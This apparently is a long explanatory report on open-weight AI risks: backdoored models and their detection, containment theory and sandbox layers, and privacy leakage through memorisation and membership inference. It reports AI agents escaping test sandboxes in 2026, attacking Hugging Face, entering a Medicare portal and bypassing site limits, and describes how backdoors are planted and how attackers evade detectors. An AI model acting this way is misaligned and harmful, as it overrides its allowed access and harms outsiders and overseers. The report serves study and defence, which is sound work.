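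Someone can also hide a change in a model's chat template, a small script that arranges each conversation into the form the model expects. In one common format, the template is in the same file as the weights, and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) notes that changing it takes only ordinary editing tools and no training. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model collections on Hugging Face and found five malicious models altered in this way, with 2,428 downloads between them.

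Calling the people who downloaded these models "victims" is probably too strong. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to two models whose attacker activated the harmful template only on November 26, the day before the scan appeared. Earlier copies contained the malware but nothing to start it. Five models out of 3.3 million is also a very low rate, though a scan for one kind of tampering can't show how many models have poisoned weights.

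### What a signature proves

Users can check whether they have the files a developer released. The check works like this:

1. The developer runs the model's files through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string, typically 256 bits long. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same one.
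2. The developer signs the hash with a private key that only it holds.
3. The user downloads the files and the signature, and computes the hash again.
4. The user's software checks the signature against the new hash and the developer's public key. If the files have changed, the check fails.

The hash alone would be enough if the user got it from somewhere the attacker couldn't reach. But if the hash is posted beside the model, whoever swaps the model can swap the hash too. The signature solves this problem because the attacker can't produce a valid one without the signing key.

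A signature proves that the files haven't changed since someone with the key signed them, but not that the model was clean at the time.

| What happened | Does the signature pass? |
|---|---|
| Someone edited the weights after signing | No |
| Someone changed the chat template after signing | No, provided the signature covers that file |
| An impostor signed an altered model under a similar name | Yes, but as the impostor's model |
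| A volunteer compressed the model to fit on a laptop | No, even if the change is harmless |
| The developer unknowingly trained on poisoned documents | Yes |
| An insider added a backdoor before signing | Yes |
| A thief stole the key and signed an altered model | Yes |

PoisonGPT is an example of an altered model distributed by an impostor. Google (2023) argued that signatures would expose such an attack, because the altered model would either fail the check or lead back to whoever signed it. This holds if the user checks the signer's name, but a user who overlooks a missing "h" in the web address could overlook it again in the signature.

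The volunteer's case matters because many people run modified copies. The five malicious models found in November were advertised as "uncensored" versions of existing ones, so the original developers' signatures could never have matched them. Anyone who wants a modified model therefore has to trust the person who modified it.

Tools for signing models exist. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free program that signs and checks them, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes adding a common signing standard to the model libraries of NVIDIA and Google's Kaggle.

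### Records and permissions

Users need records of where the data and weights came from to learn what happened to a model before it was signed. Google proposed adding SLSA, a standard way of describing how software was built, to model signatures. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* covers similar signed records for training datasets and models. If the hashes of each stage's inputs and outputs are recorded, an investigator who finds that a dataset was poisoned can work out which models were trained on it.

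But a record can truthfully name a dataset that nobody knows is poisoned. It is also hard to check independently. Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in the hardware makes it practically impossible to repeat a training run and get the same weights, and a large model would often cost too much to retrain anyway. (Their company was building a tool to prove where models came from, so it had an interest in stressing the problem.)

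Permissions limit who can change a model. Hugging Face lets only an organisation's own administrators upload under its name, which is why the PoisonGPT upload needed a misspelled name. Microsoft recommends securing the whole process of building and deploying a model. Inside a company, that could mean letting few people overwrite the weights, requiring a second person to approve each change, and using software to compare hashes whenever the files move. A developer should control permission to read the weights separately from permission to write to them, because someone can steal weights with read access alone but needs write access to tamper with them. These controls don't stop poisoned data, because the developer's own authorised training run then creates the backdoor.

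### Searching for a backdoor

The remaining option is to examine the model itself. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on three signs:

- A backdoored model pays attention to the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output often becomes much less random.
- It tends to leak fragments of the examples that someone used to poison it.
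- Part of the trigger is often enough to set it off.

The scanner extracts memorised text, picks suspicious strings from it, scores them against these signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It found 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed outputs and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low. If the true rate were 20%, a sample that small would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. Even a 1% rate would be a nuisance on a large site. If 100 of 100,000 models had backdoors, the scanner would find about 88 of them and also flag 999 clean models. Someone could then test the suggested triggers to see which were real, but that takes more work.

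A backdoor is harder to detect when its trigger isn't a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak its poisoned training data, using a backdoor triggered by the subject of Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples had anything to do with Harry Potter.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested other search methods on a collection of about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. The best method tried about 24,000 tokens and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had made the test easier by putting the trigger on the list. More sophisticated searches never found the trigger and turned up general-purpose jailbreaks instead. Triggers that depend on a subject were the hardest to find, which makes it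 harder to check whether a model is secretly loyal to one person. One useful clue was that some backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to 10 percentage points while other scores barely moved.

Attackers can also adapt to a known detector. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but for none of 16 when the attacker planned around the method.

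Another approach is to catch the backdoor as it activates. In 2024 Anthropic trained simple probes on the internal signals of the *Sleeper Agents* models. Given one prompt that would set off the bad behaviour and one that wouldn't, a probe scored the dangerous one higher more than 99% of the time. But the best of 1,000 random probes reached 95.3%, so the backdoors in these models may have been unusually easy to detect, and Anthropic warns that this could be because of how it built them. Detecting a trigger also doesn't necessarily let a developer switch off its effect. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), many of the internal features that best revealed a trigger made little difference when the researchers disabled them.

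Hu and colleagues think the more practical defence is to check an agent's actions before they take effect. Whatever the trigger is, the agent still has to issue the harmful command, and a person or a program can block it. This works for commands but not for false answers, such as a history tutor giving the wrong name for the first man on the moon.

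## Can an AI system be reliably contained?

A developer can confine an AI system fairly well if the system has little to do. A useful system is much harder to confine, because every channel that lets it help people also lets it affect them in ways nobody intended. In the summer of 2026, two leading developers disclosed that their agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Both have since changed how they isolate agents.

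### From the box to the sandbox

The problem is older than modern AI. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to let a program work on private data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. He pointed out that programs can leak data through routes nobody built for communication. For example, a program can send a message by varying how heavily it uses a shared computer, and a second program can read the message from the resulting changes in speed.

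In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, tested a different weakness, the person guarding the AI. He played a confined AI and communicated only by text with a volunteer gatekeeper, who could let it out. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) recounts that Yudkowsky escaped in three of five games. Another experimenter, Corwin, reported similar results from a larger series.

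These games are weak evidence about AI. Yudkowsky didn't publish the conversations, the gatekeepers knew they weren't releasing a real AI, and with five games the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But they suggest that conversation alone can change the mind of someone who intends to keep an AI contained.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a narrower design, an "Oracle" that would only answer questions. Its answers would be its only channel to the outside world, but people act on answers. If an Oracle designs a drug that no chemist fully understands, someone still has to decide whether to make it. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

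Closing the last channel doesn't help either. The philosopher David Chalmers observed that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless", in a line that *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes. Fox gives the reason for "pointless": a system with no information about the real world can't help with any real problem. Every channel a developer opens involves the same trade:

| Channel | What it is good for | What else it allows |
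|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Advice, analysis, designs | Misleading or persuading the reader |
| Running code | Writing and testing software | Attacking the machine that runs it |
| Reading the web | Current facts | Sending information out inside a request |
| Filling in forms online | Bookings, purchases | Acting on strangers who never agreed to take part |

By 2017 some researchers were treating containment mainly as a software engineering problem. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy proposed rules for sandboxes in which researchers could study AI programs. The rules were meant to protect against information leaks, manipulation of staff and cyberattacks from inside the container. Developers now use sandboxes for much the same purpose.

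### The proof that no universal checker exists

Some researchers argue that containment is mathematically impossible. The best-known argument is in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016). The final version appeared in a journal in 2021.

The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would loop forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it would loop, so the checker would be wrong about this program either way.

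Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose there is a checker, Harm(R, D), that takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running R on D will harm people.
2. Choose any program T and input I, and ask whether T halts on I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm. It first runs T on I, sealed off so that this step harms nobody. It then does something that certainly harms people.
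4. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T halts, so it harms people if and only if T halts on I.
5. Run the checker on HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T halts.
6. The checker therefore solves the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can, so the checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a control program that lets an AI program run if and only if the AI program won't harm anyone. Because no program can check this in every case, they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

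### What the proof leaves open

The reasoning is valid, but *On Controllability of AI* notes that the result applies only to a checker that must work on every possible program. A developer needs to check only one system, which it designed and can restrict.

A problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples shows. A "busy beaver" is the very simple program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. As of 2016, mathematicians had settled the question only for programs with up to four internal states, and about 40 five-state programs had resisted every attempt. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof by working on the particular programs in it.

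The proof also applies only to a checker that never approves a harmful program or blocks a harmless one. A developer could use a more cautious checker that approves a program only when it can prove the program safe, and blocks everything else. Such a checker is possible under the theory of computation, but it would also block many harmless programs.

A sandbox avoids much of the difficulty because it doesn't have to predict what a program will do. It can block every outside connection, whether or not the program would have used one for harm, and the proof doesn't apply to a rule like this. But the rule fails if the blocking software has a flaw, and it doesn't prevent harm through a channel that the developer opened on purpose.

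Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building safety into the design by assembling AI systems from a finite set of operations already proved acceptable and requiring every run to stop after a finite number of steps. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) replies that this moves the verification problem without solving it. Exhaustive search can settle a claim about any single finite system, but no procedure can confirm every true claim about finite systems of all sizes.

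A developer with one system to check could live with that limit. The number of cases is a much bigger obstacle. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts exactly 1,000 tokens long is

32,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁵⁰⁵

Nobody could test them all, even though the question is decidable in principle.

Alfonseca and colleagues also draw on Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Fox raises the more technical objection that containment depends partly on how a program computes. Two programs can give identical answers while one of them briefly writes a secret into memory, where an observer could read it. Rice's theorem doesn't cover such properties, so Fox considers it an open question whether containment is decidable, though he expects that it isn't. The six-step proof above doesn't use Rice's theorem, so this objection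 doesn't apply to it if "harm" means what a program does to the world.

Alfonseca and colleagues address the objection about restricted systems. Formal verification, which proves that a program has chosen properties, works for narrow uses such as train scheduling, but they argue that a system meant to help with epidemics or poverty has to be too general for it. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about which systems people will want, which the theorem doesn't establish. They also acknowledge that people safely run billions of programs without proof of safety, but doubt that the same confidence would be reasonable for a superintelligence.

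### The layers of a present-day sandbox

Engineers don't have a proof that their sandboxes hold, so they use several layers and hope that a failure in one won't matter.

| Layer | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Isolated machine | The agent's code can damage only a disposable computer, and not the developer's other systems |
| Network limits | The agent can't reach the internet or the company's internal network |
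| Narrow permissions | An agent that does reach something finds few files, passwords or controls it can use |
| Logging | People can see what the agent did and work out what it affected |
| A means of stopping the run | A person or program can end the run before the damage spreads |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The sandbox's only outside connection should be to the model, and the access keys should stay outside the sandbox. Testers should verify the configuration before every evaluation.

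Before the real test, testers should have the model try to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to finish it. In prompts, they should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the model is told it has no access but finds that it does, it may conclude that the real systems it has found are part of a simulation.

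Anthropic has also built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, whereas an ordinary log only helps after the action has run.

Several layers of containment matter because developers run these tests thousands of times, which makes even a rare escape likely to happen at least once. Suppose a single layer fails in one run out of 1,000. Over 5,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is 99.3%. A second layer that misses one escape in 100 lowers it to about 5%, and a third just as good lowers it to 0.05%. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the layers fail independently. But layers that depend on the same software can fail together, and an agent that discovers a flaw can use it repeatedly.

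Anthropic admits that before the summer of 2026 it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. An outside tester then left internet access open by mistake, and in three incidents Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems without having to defeat any barrier.

### The July 2026 failure at OpenAI

METR, an independent evaluation group, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days after OpenAI's test isolation failed in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

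Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the models, datasets or applications it hosts for the public, and verified that its own published software was clean. It was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, advised users to replace their access tokens and reported the incident to law enforcement.

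Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11 | Agents first run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
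| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its responsibility |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

OpenAI therefore took nine days to connect its own agents to the break-in, and Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack by then. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports the July 17 contact.

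OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the research model that had led the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists broader changes:

- More isolated sandboxes, and network controls meant to ensure that one compromised component can't open a route to the internet by itself.
- Mandatory monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
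- Automated alerts to staff. For the most severe ones, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- A pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

These agents can do a lot in thirty minutes. Hugging Face's log of the attack had more than 17,000 events over six days, an average of about 60 every half hour. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

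OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, so this is weaker evidence than catching a new one would be.

### Testing without the live internet

In October Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company did so because Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic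 judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the summer's break-ins.

The UK's AI Security Institute has stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests. When it deliberately enabled access in a test of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

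Cutting off web access during tests protects outsiders but makes the tests less like ordinary use. Many customers' agents have web access, so a developer that tests only on saved or simulated pages may not see some kinds of misbehaviour until after release. The restriction still seems worthwhile when testing dangerous abilities, because the people who run live websites never agreed to be part of an experiment.

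### When isolation keeps other people out

Containment can also hide an AI system from people who have good reason to inspect it. A thief can run stolen weights on disconnected machines, out of reach of the developer and any auditor. Like a developer, the thief has to trade isolation against usefulness, because the copy is useful only if its output leaves those machines. A fraud ring has to send messages, which victims and banks can trace. But an intelligence agency that uses a copy to sort documents it already holds may leave no sign that outsiders can detect.

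An insider could hide an unauthorised run among the thousands of legitimate ones on a company's own machines. Anthropic has reduced the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. An employee who could both start a run and edit its logs might still hide an unauthorised run, so it makes sense to give those permissions to different people.

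A secretive developer is a harder case because it is often doing nothing unlawful. Companies use new models internally before release, and never release some of them. Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, examine this internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They warn that when a company uses AI systems for its own AI research, the systems could slip out of control, or the company could gain a great deal of power, without anyone outside noticing. They recommend sharing selected information about internal systems with outsiders.

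OpenAI describes the model that led the attack on Hugging Face as an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and never intended for release. It ran without many of the protections that OpenAI gives its customers' models. One OpenAI team had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant those signs were. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* lists a *New York Times* report that top executives had ignored two employees who raised security concerns months earlier.

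The public learned about this because the containment failed. In September, researchers at the start-up Parse published their own reconstruction of the agents' activity, which OpenAI said was consistent with what it was already investigating. If the sandbox had held, outsiders would have had no intrusion to study and might never have heard of the model.

Even after the incident, OpenAI decided how much outside reviewers would examine. Forlini reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at July 7 to 13, although the events leading up to the breach began in May. The reviewers received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, which METR called an excellent precedent. The public still depends mostly on OpenAI's account for the earlier weeks.

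Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in a statement published by OpenAI that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company's business depends on openly shared models, so his position is partly commercial. But fewer people can misuse a dangerous model if it stays inside a company, and publishing the details of a flaw before someone fixes it helps attackers.

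A developer can close the channels out of a sandbox and still allow outside oversight. It could tell a government or an independent auditor that a model exists and send them copies of the logs over a one-way connection. An agent could write text in the logs to mislead whoever reads them, but this channel is much more limited than an internet connection, and the developer's own staff already face the same risk.

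## How do uncontrolled copies affect privacy?

An AI model can reproduce some of its training text, including personal details, and once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can delete those details from every copy. For most people the risk from a large general model is probably small, because these models mainly memorise text that appears many times. The risk is greater with models fine-tuned on private records. Uncontrolled copies also protect privacy, since someone who runs a model on their own computer doesn't have to send their questions to a company.

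### What a model can reproduce

During training, a model mostly learns general patterns, but these can't predict details such as a phone number. If a passage containing such details appears often enough in the training data, the model may store it in its weights and later repeat it word for word, which researchers call memorisation. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times the passage appears in the training data and the amount of the passage in the prompt.

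*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts that early studies extracted hundreds of verbatim passages of training text, some rare and sensitive, just by querying a model. Later researchers recovered gigabytes of training text from various models and bypassed ChatGPT's safety training to extract more.

Closed models still leak long passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the longest nearly verbatim passage of the first Harry Potter book that each of four commercial models produced. It was 9,070 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 for Grok 3 and 821 for GPT-4.1.

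A person who holds the weights can probe the model without a hosted service's limits or logs, and can also calculate the exact probability of any passage:

P(passage) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁)

Here each y is a token, and each p is the model's probability for that token given the ones before it. These probabilities can reveal memorised text that ordinary use would miss. Suppose a model assigns a probability of nearly 100% to every token in a passage except one, where it gives the right token 40% and a wrong one 45%. The model never completes the passage if it always picks the most likely token, but it does so about 40% of the time if it samples according to the probabilities.

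*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tested how many passages of *The Great Gatsby* could be extracted from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Picking the likeliest token each time extracted 7.24% of the passages tested, while using the model's token probabilities raised the figure to 20.91%.

This calculation only works for someone who already has the text, so it is better for confirming a suspicion than for discovering secrets. But *Retracing the Past* (2025) extracted training text without needing any of it beforehand. It reports verbatim extraction rates of up to 22.2% for the same Llama 2 model and 16.0% for an older one, compared with 2.8% and 1.0% for other methods under similar conditions.

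Famous books are a poor guide to the risk for an ordinary person, because the web holds many copies of *The Great Gatsby* but may show a private address only once or twice. The risk is higher for someone whose details strangers have reposted hundreds of times, perhaps as part of a harassment campaign.

### Finding out whose records a developer used

An attacker can learn something private without extracting any text. If a clinic trains a model only on the records of its HIV patients, anyone who learns that a man's record was in the training data also learns his diagnosis. An attempt to find out whether a particular record was used in training is called a membership inference attack.

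In the strongest attacks, the attacker trains many "reference" models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models with up to 1 billion parameters. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random record from outside the training data. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

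Under normal training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size and was 0.553 for the largest model, barely better than guessing. Each attack used 128 reference models, which nobody could afford to train for a leading model. Cheaper attacks often do no better than chance.

Attacks that identify training texts worked better when the model had seen each text more than once. The AUC was 0.620 for a small model that saw each text once, and 0.744 when Hayes and colleagues trained the same design twice on half as much text. They also found no correlation between how easily an attack could identify a text as training data and how easily it could extract that text, so developers have to test for both risks.

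### Models fine-tuned on private records

Fine-tuning often trains a model on a small dataset several times, and this repetition makes records easier to identify. The data may also be more sensitive than web text. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) notes that medical datasets typically include patient records and that models can leak them after release.

In one set of tests from *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the best attack reached an AUC of about 0.72, while most others scored around 0.6. So fine-tuning doesn't expose every record, but even when the average score is modest, a few people's records can be unusual enough to recognise easily.

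An attacker who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning has a further advantage, because the difference between them comes from the private data. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes research that compared the two sets of weights to pick out likely training examples from a large pool. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model and publishes the result gives everyone both sets. Guarding the fine-tuned weights as carefully as the patient records would be safer.

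Private data can also pass from one model to another. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that open-weight models repeat many of their training prompts, and argues that a company distilling such a model is therefore partly training on the original data. A distilled copy could contain someone's details even if its developer never collected them.

### Deleting one person from a thousand copies

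Suppose a woman finds that an open-weight model gives her home address when someone types her name. She asks the developer to remove her data, but a thousand people have already downloaded the model.

1. The developer deletes her address from its training data. This protects future models but doesn't change the existing weights.
2. It corrects the model. Retraining from scratch without her data would work, but it would cost too much for a leading model, so the developer is more likely to use unlearning to make the address very unlikely to appear.
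3. It publishes the corrected weights and withdraws the old ones.
4. It notifies the people who have copies, if it knows who they are.

The developer's own service now protects her, but the thousand copies still contain her address until their holders act. If each holder independently has a 99% chance of replacing the old copy, about ten old copies will remain on average. The chance that none remains is

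0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%

or about one in 23,000. Anyone with an old copy can also share it again. And if someone compares the old and new weights, the passages that have suddenly become unlikely may show what the developer tried to remove.

Even in the corrected model, a little further training could bring the address back. Proving that unlearning worked is also hard. The ideal test would compare the model with one that never saw the data, but a developer that could afford to train that second model wouldn't need unlearning. Britain's data protection regulator has asked for practical evidence that unlearning and output filters work, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

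European law gives the woman some help. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers such cases. A regulator can order a developer that used personal data unlawfully to erase the data or, where that is proportionate, the whole model. The developer may also have to notify organisations that use the model. But a developer that published its weights on a public site may have no list of who downloaded them, and an order to erase its own model doesn't remove the copies other people hold.

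### When a model counts as personal data

If a model is anonymous, the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to it. Some developers would like to treat every finished model this way, since weights are only numbers. The EDPB rejected that as a general rule. It said that regulators should judge each model separately, and that a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

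- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident

The opinion says regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from a model, including after an unintended disclosure. A developer that keeps its weights private therefore has to consider what a thief could extract. The opinion also says that a public model may need tougher testing than one that only employees can use. Output filters can help prevent extraction through queries but may do nothing against someone with direct access to the weights.

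The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until October 30, add that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. Three of its points would make it hard to call an open-weight model anonymous, if regulators apply them to models:

- The assessment should cover everyone who is meant to receive the data, and anyone can download open weights.
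- A ban in a contract doesn't count as a legal prohibition, so a licence that forbids extraction would not be enough.
- Anonymous data can become personal again as techniques improve. A developer can reassess its model every year but can't recall the copies if the answer changes.

Because deletion works badly, it makes sense to collect less data in the first place. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, suggest excluding websites that are full of certain kinds of personal data and replacing some real data with synthetic data. In Britain, the ICO says that people's data rights cover training data, fine-tuning data, outputs and prompts. Jameson explains in *Mind the gap* that the ICO's October 2026 expectations for developers broadly match the EU's but differ on documentation and on especially sensitive data.

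### A privacy limit built into the weights

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Suppose D and D′ are two training sets that differ by a single record, M is the randomised training process, and S is any set of possible models. Training is differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Adding or removing one record can't make any result much more or less likely. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the likelihood can change, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails.

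Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters, in this way from the start. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ is about one in nine billion. Ignoring δ, studying the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a record was in the training data by at most e², or about 7.4. An attacker who starts out 50% sure can therefore become at most about 88% sure, and one who starts at 0.1% can reach only about 0.7%.

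Each training step worked roughly as follows:

1. The software took a random batch of about 518,000 text sequences.
2. It calculated how each sequence would change the weights, and shrank any change above a fixed size.
3. It combined the changes and added random noise, so that no single sequence had much effect on the total.
4. It updated the weights and started again, for 100,000 steps in all.

For open weights, differential privacy has an important advantage over unlearning and filters. It limits how much the weights themselves can reveal about any one training example, so the limit holds for every copy, and nobody can weaken it by probing the model or fine-tuning it on other data. Google trained a Gemma model this way, then gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. The test detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier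 Gemma model had memorised some text.

The cost in ability was large:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, no differential privacy | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

Google says VaultGemma is about as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Comparing it with Gemma 3 probably overstates how much privacy protection reduces ability, because VaultGemma also used an older design and training recipe. VaultGemma also makes more factual errors than Gemma 3. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factual accuracy scores on AI topics of 43.2% for VaultGemma and 51.9% for Gemma 3.

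VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. If the same document appears in seven sequences, the combined limit is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which offers no real protection. Some documents could appear that often in the training data, and a person's address could appear in many different documents. Differential privacy therefore protects rare details best. Applying it only during fine-tuning takes less compute but doesn't protect anything the model memorised in pre-training.

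### Images and voices of real people

People can use altered models to violate someone's privacy even if the original training data contained nothing about that person. An abuser can supply photographs or recordings of someone and use an altered model to make sexual images of them or imitate their voice. Abusers already use modified image generators to make sexual images of children. Training the original model with differential privacy wouldn't prevent this, because the abuser adds the personal data afterwards.

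A company that hosts an image or voice generator can require consent, refuse requests and close accounts. Someone who runs an altered copy privately avoids these controls, and the victim may not know who made the material. A website can remove an image, but whoever has the copy can make more. Under the EDPB's opinion, a model fine-tuned to mimic one person's voice can't be anonymous, so the file falls under privacy law. The victim therefore has rights over the model as well as the recordings, but can exercise those rights only if someone can find who has the model.

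### The Medicare portal breach

An AI agent can also obtain private files that were never in its training data. On June 18, 2026, about three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, 84 days later, on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*.

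The Australian government said the agent had accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient or client records. This is reassuring, but OpenAI conducted the review itself. The prime minister complained that the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*), and an OpenAI executive later apologised to members of parliament.

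If the agent had reached patient records, those patients would have gone twelve weeks without a warning. But OpenAI at least had records to review and could notify the agency. If a stranger's private copy had reached patient records, there might have been nobody to send even a late warning.

### What a private copy protects

People type medical symptoms, legal problems and other people's secrets into AI services. The company that runs the service can usually read these prompts, and an employee, a hacker or a court may later get access to them. A person who runs a model locally can avoid creating that record. This is especially useful to doctors, lawyers and journalists, who have duties to protect what people tell them.

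A local copy can still expose personal data. If its harness can search the web, it may send personal details in a search request, and malware in a downloaded model could steal files. The user also has to secure the computer, and may have to accept a weaker model that fits on that computer.

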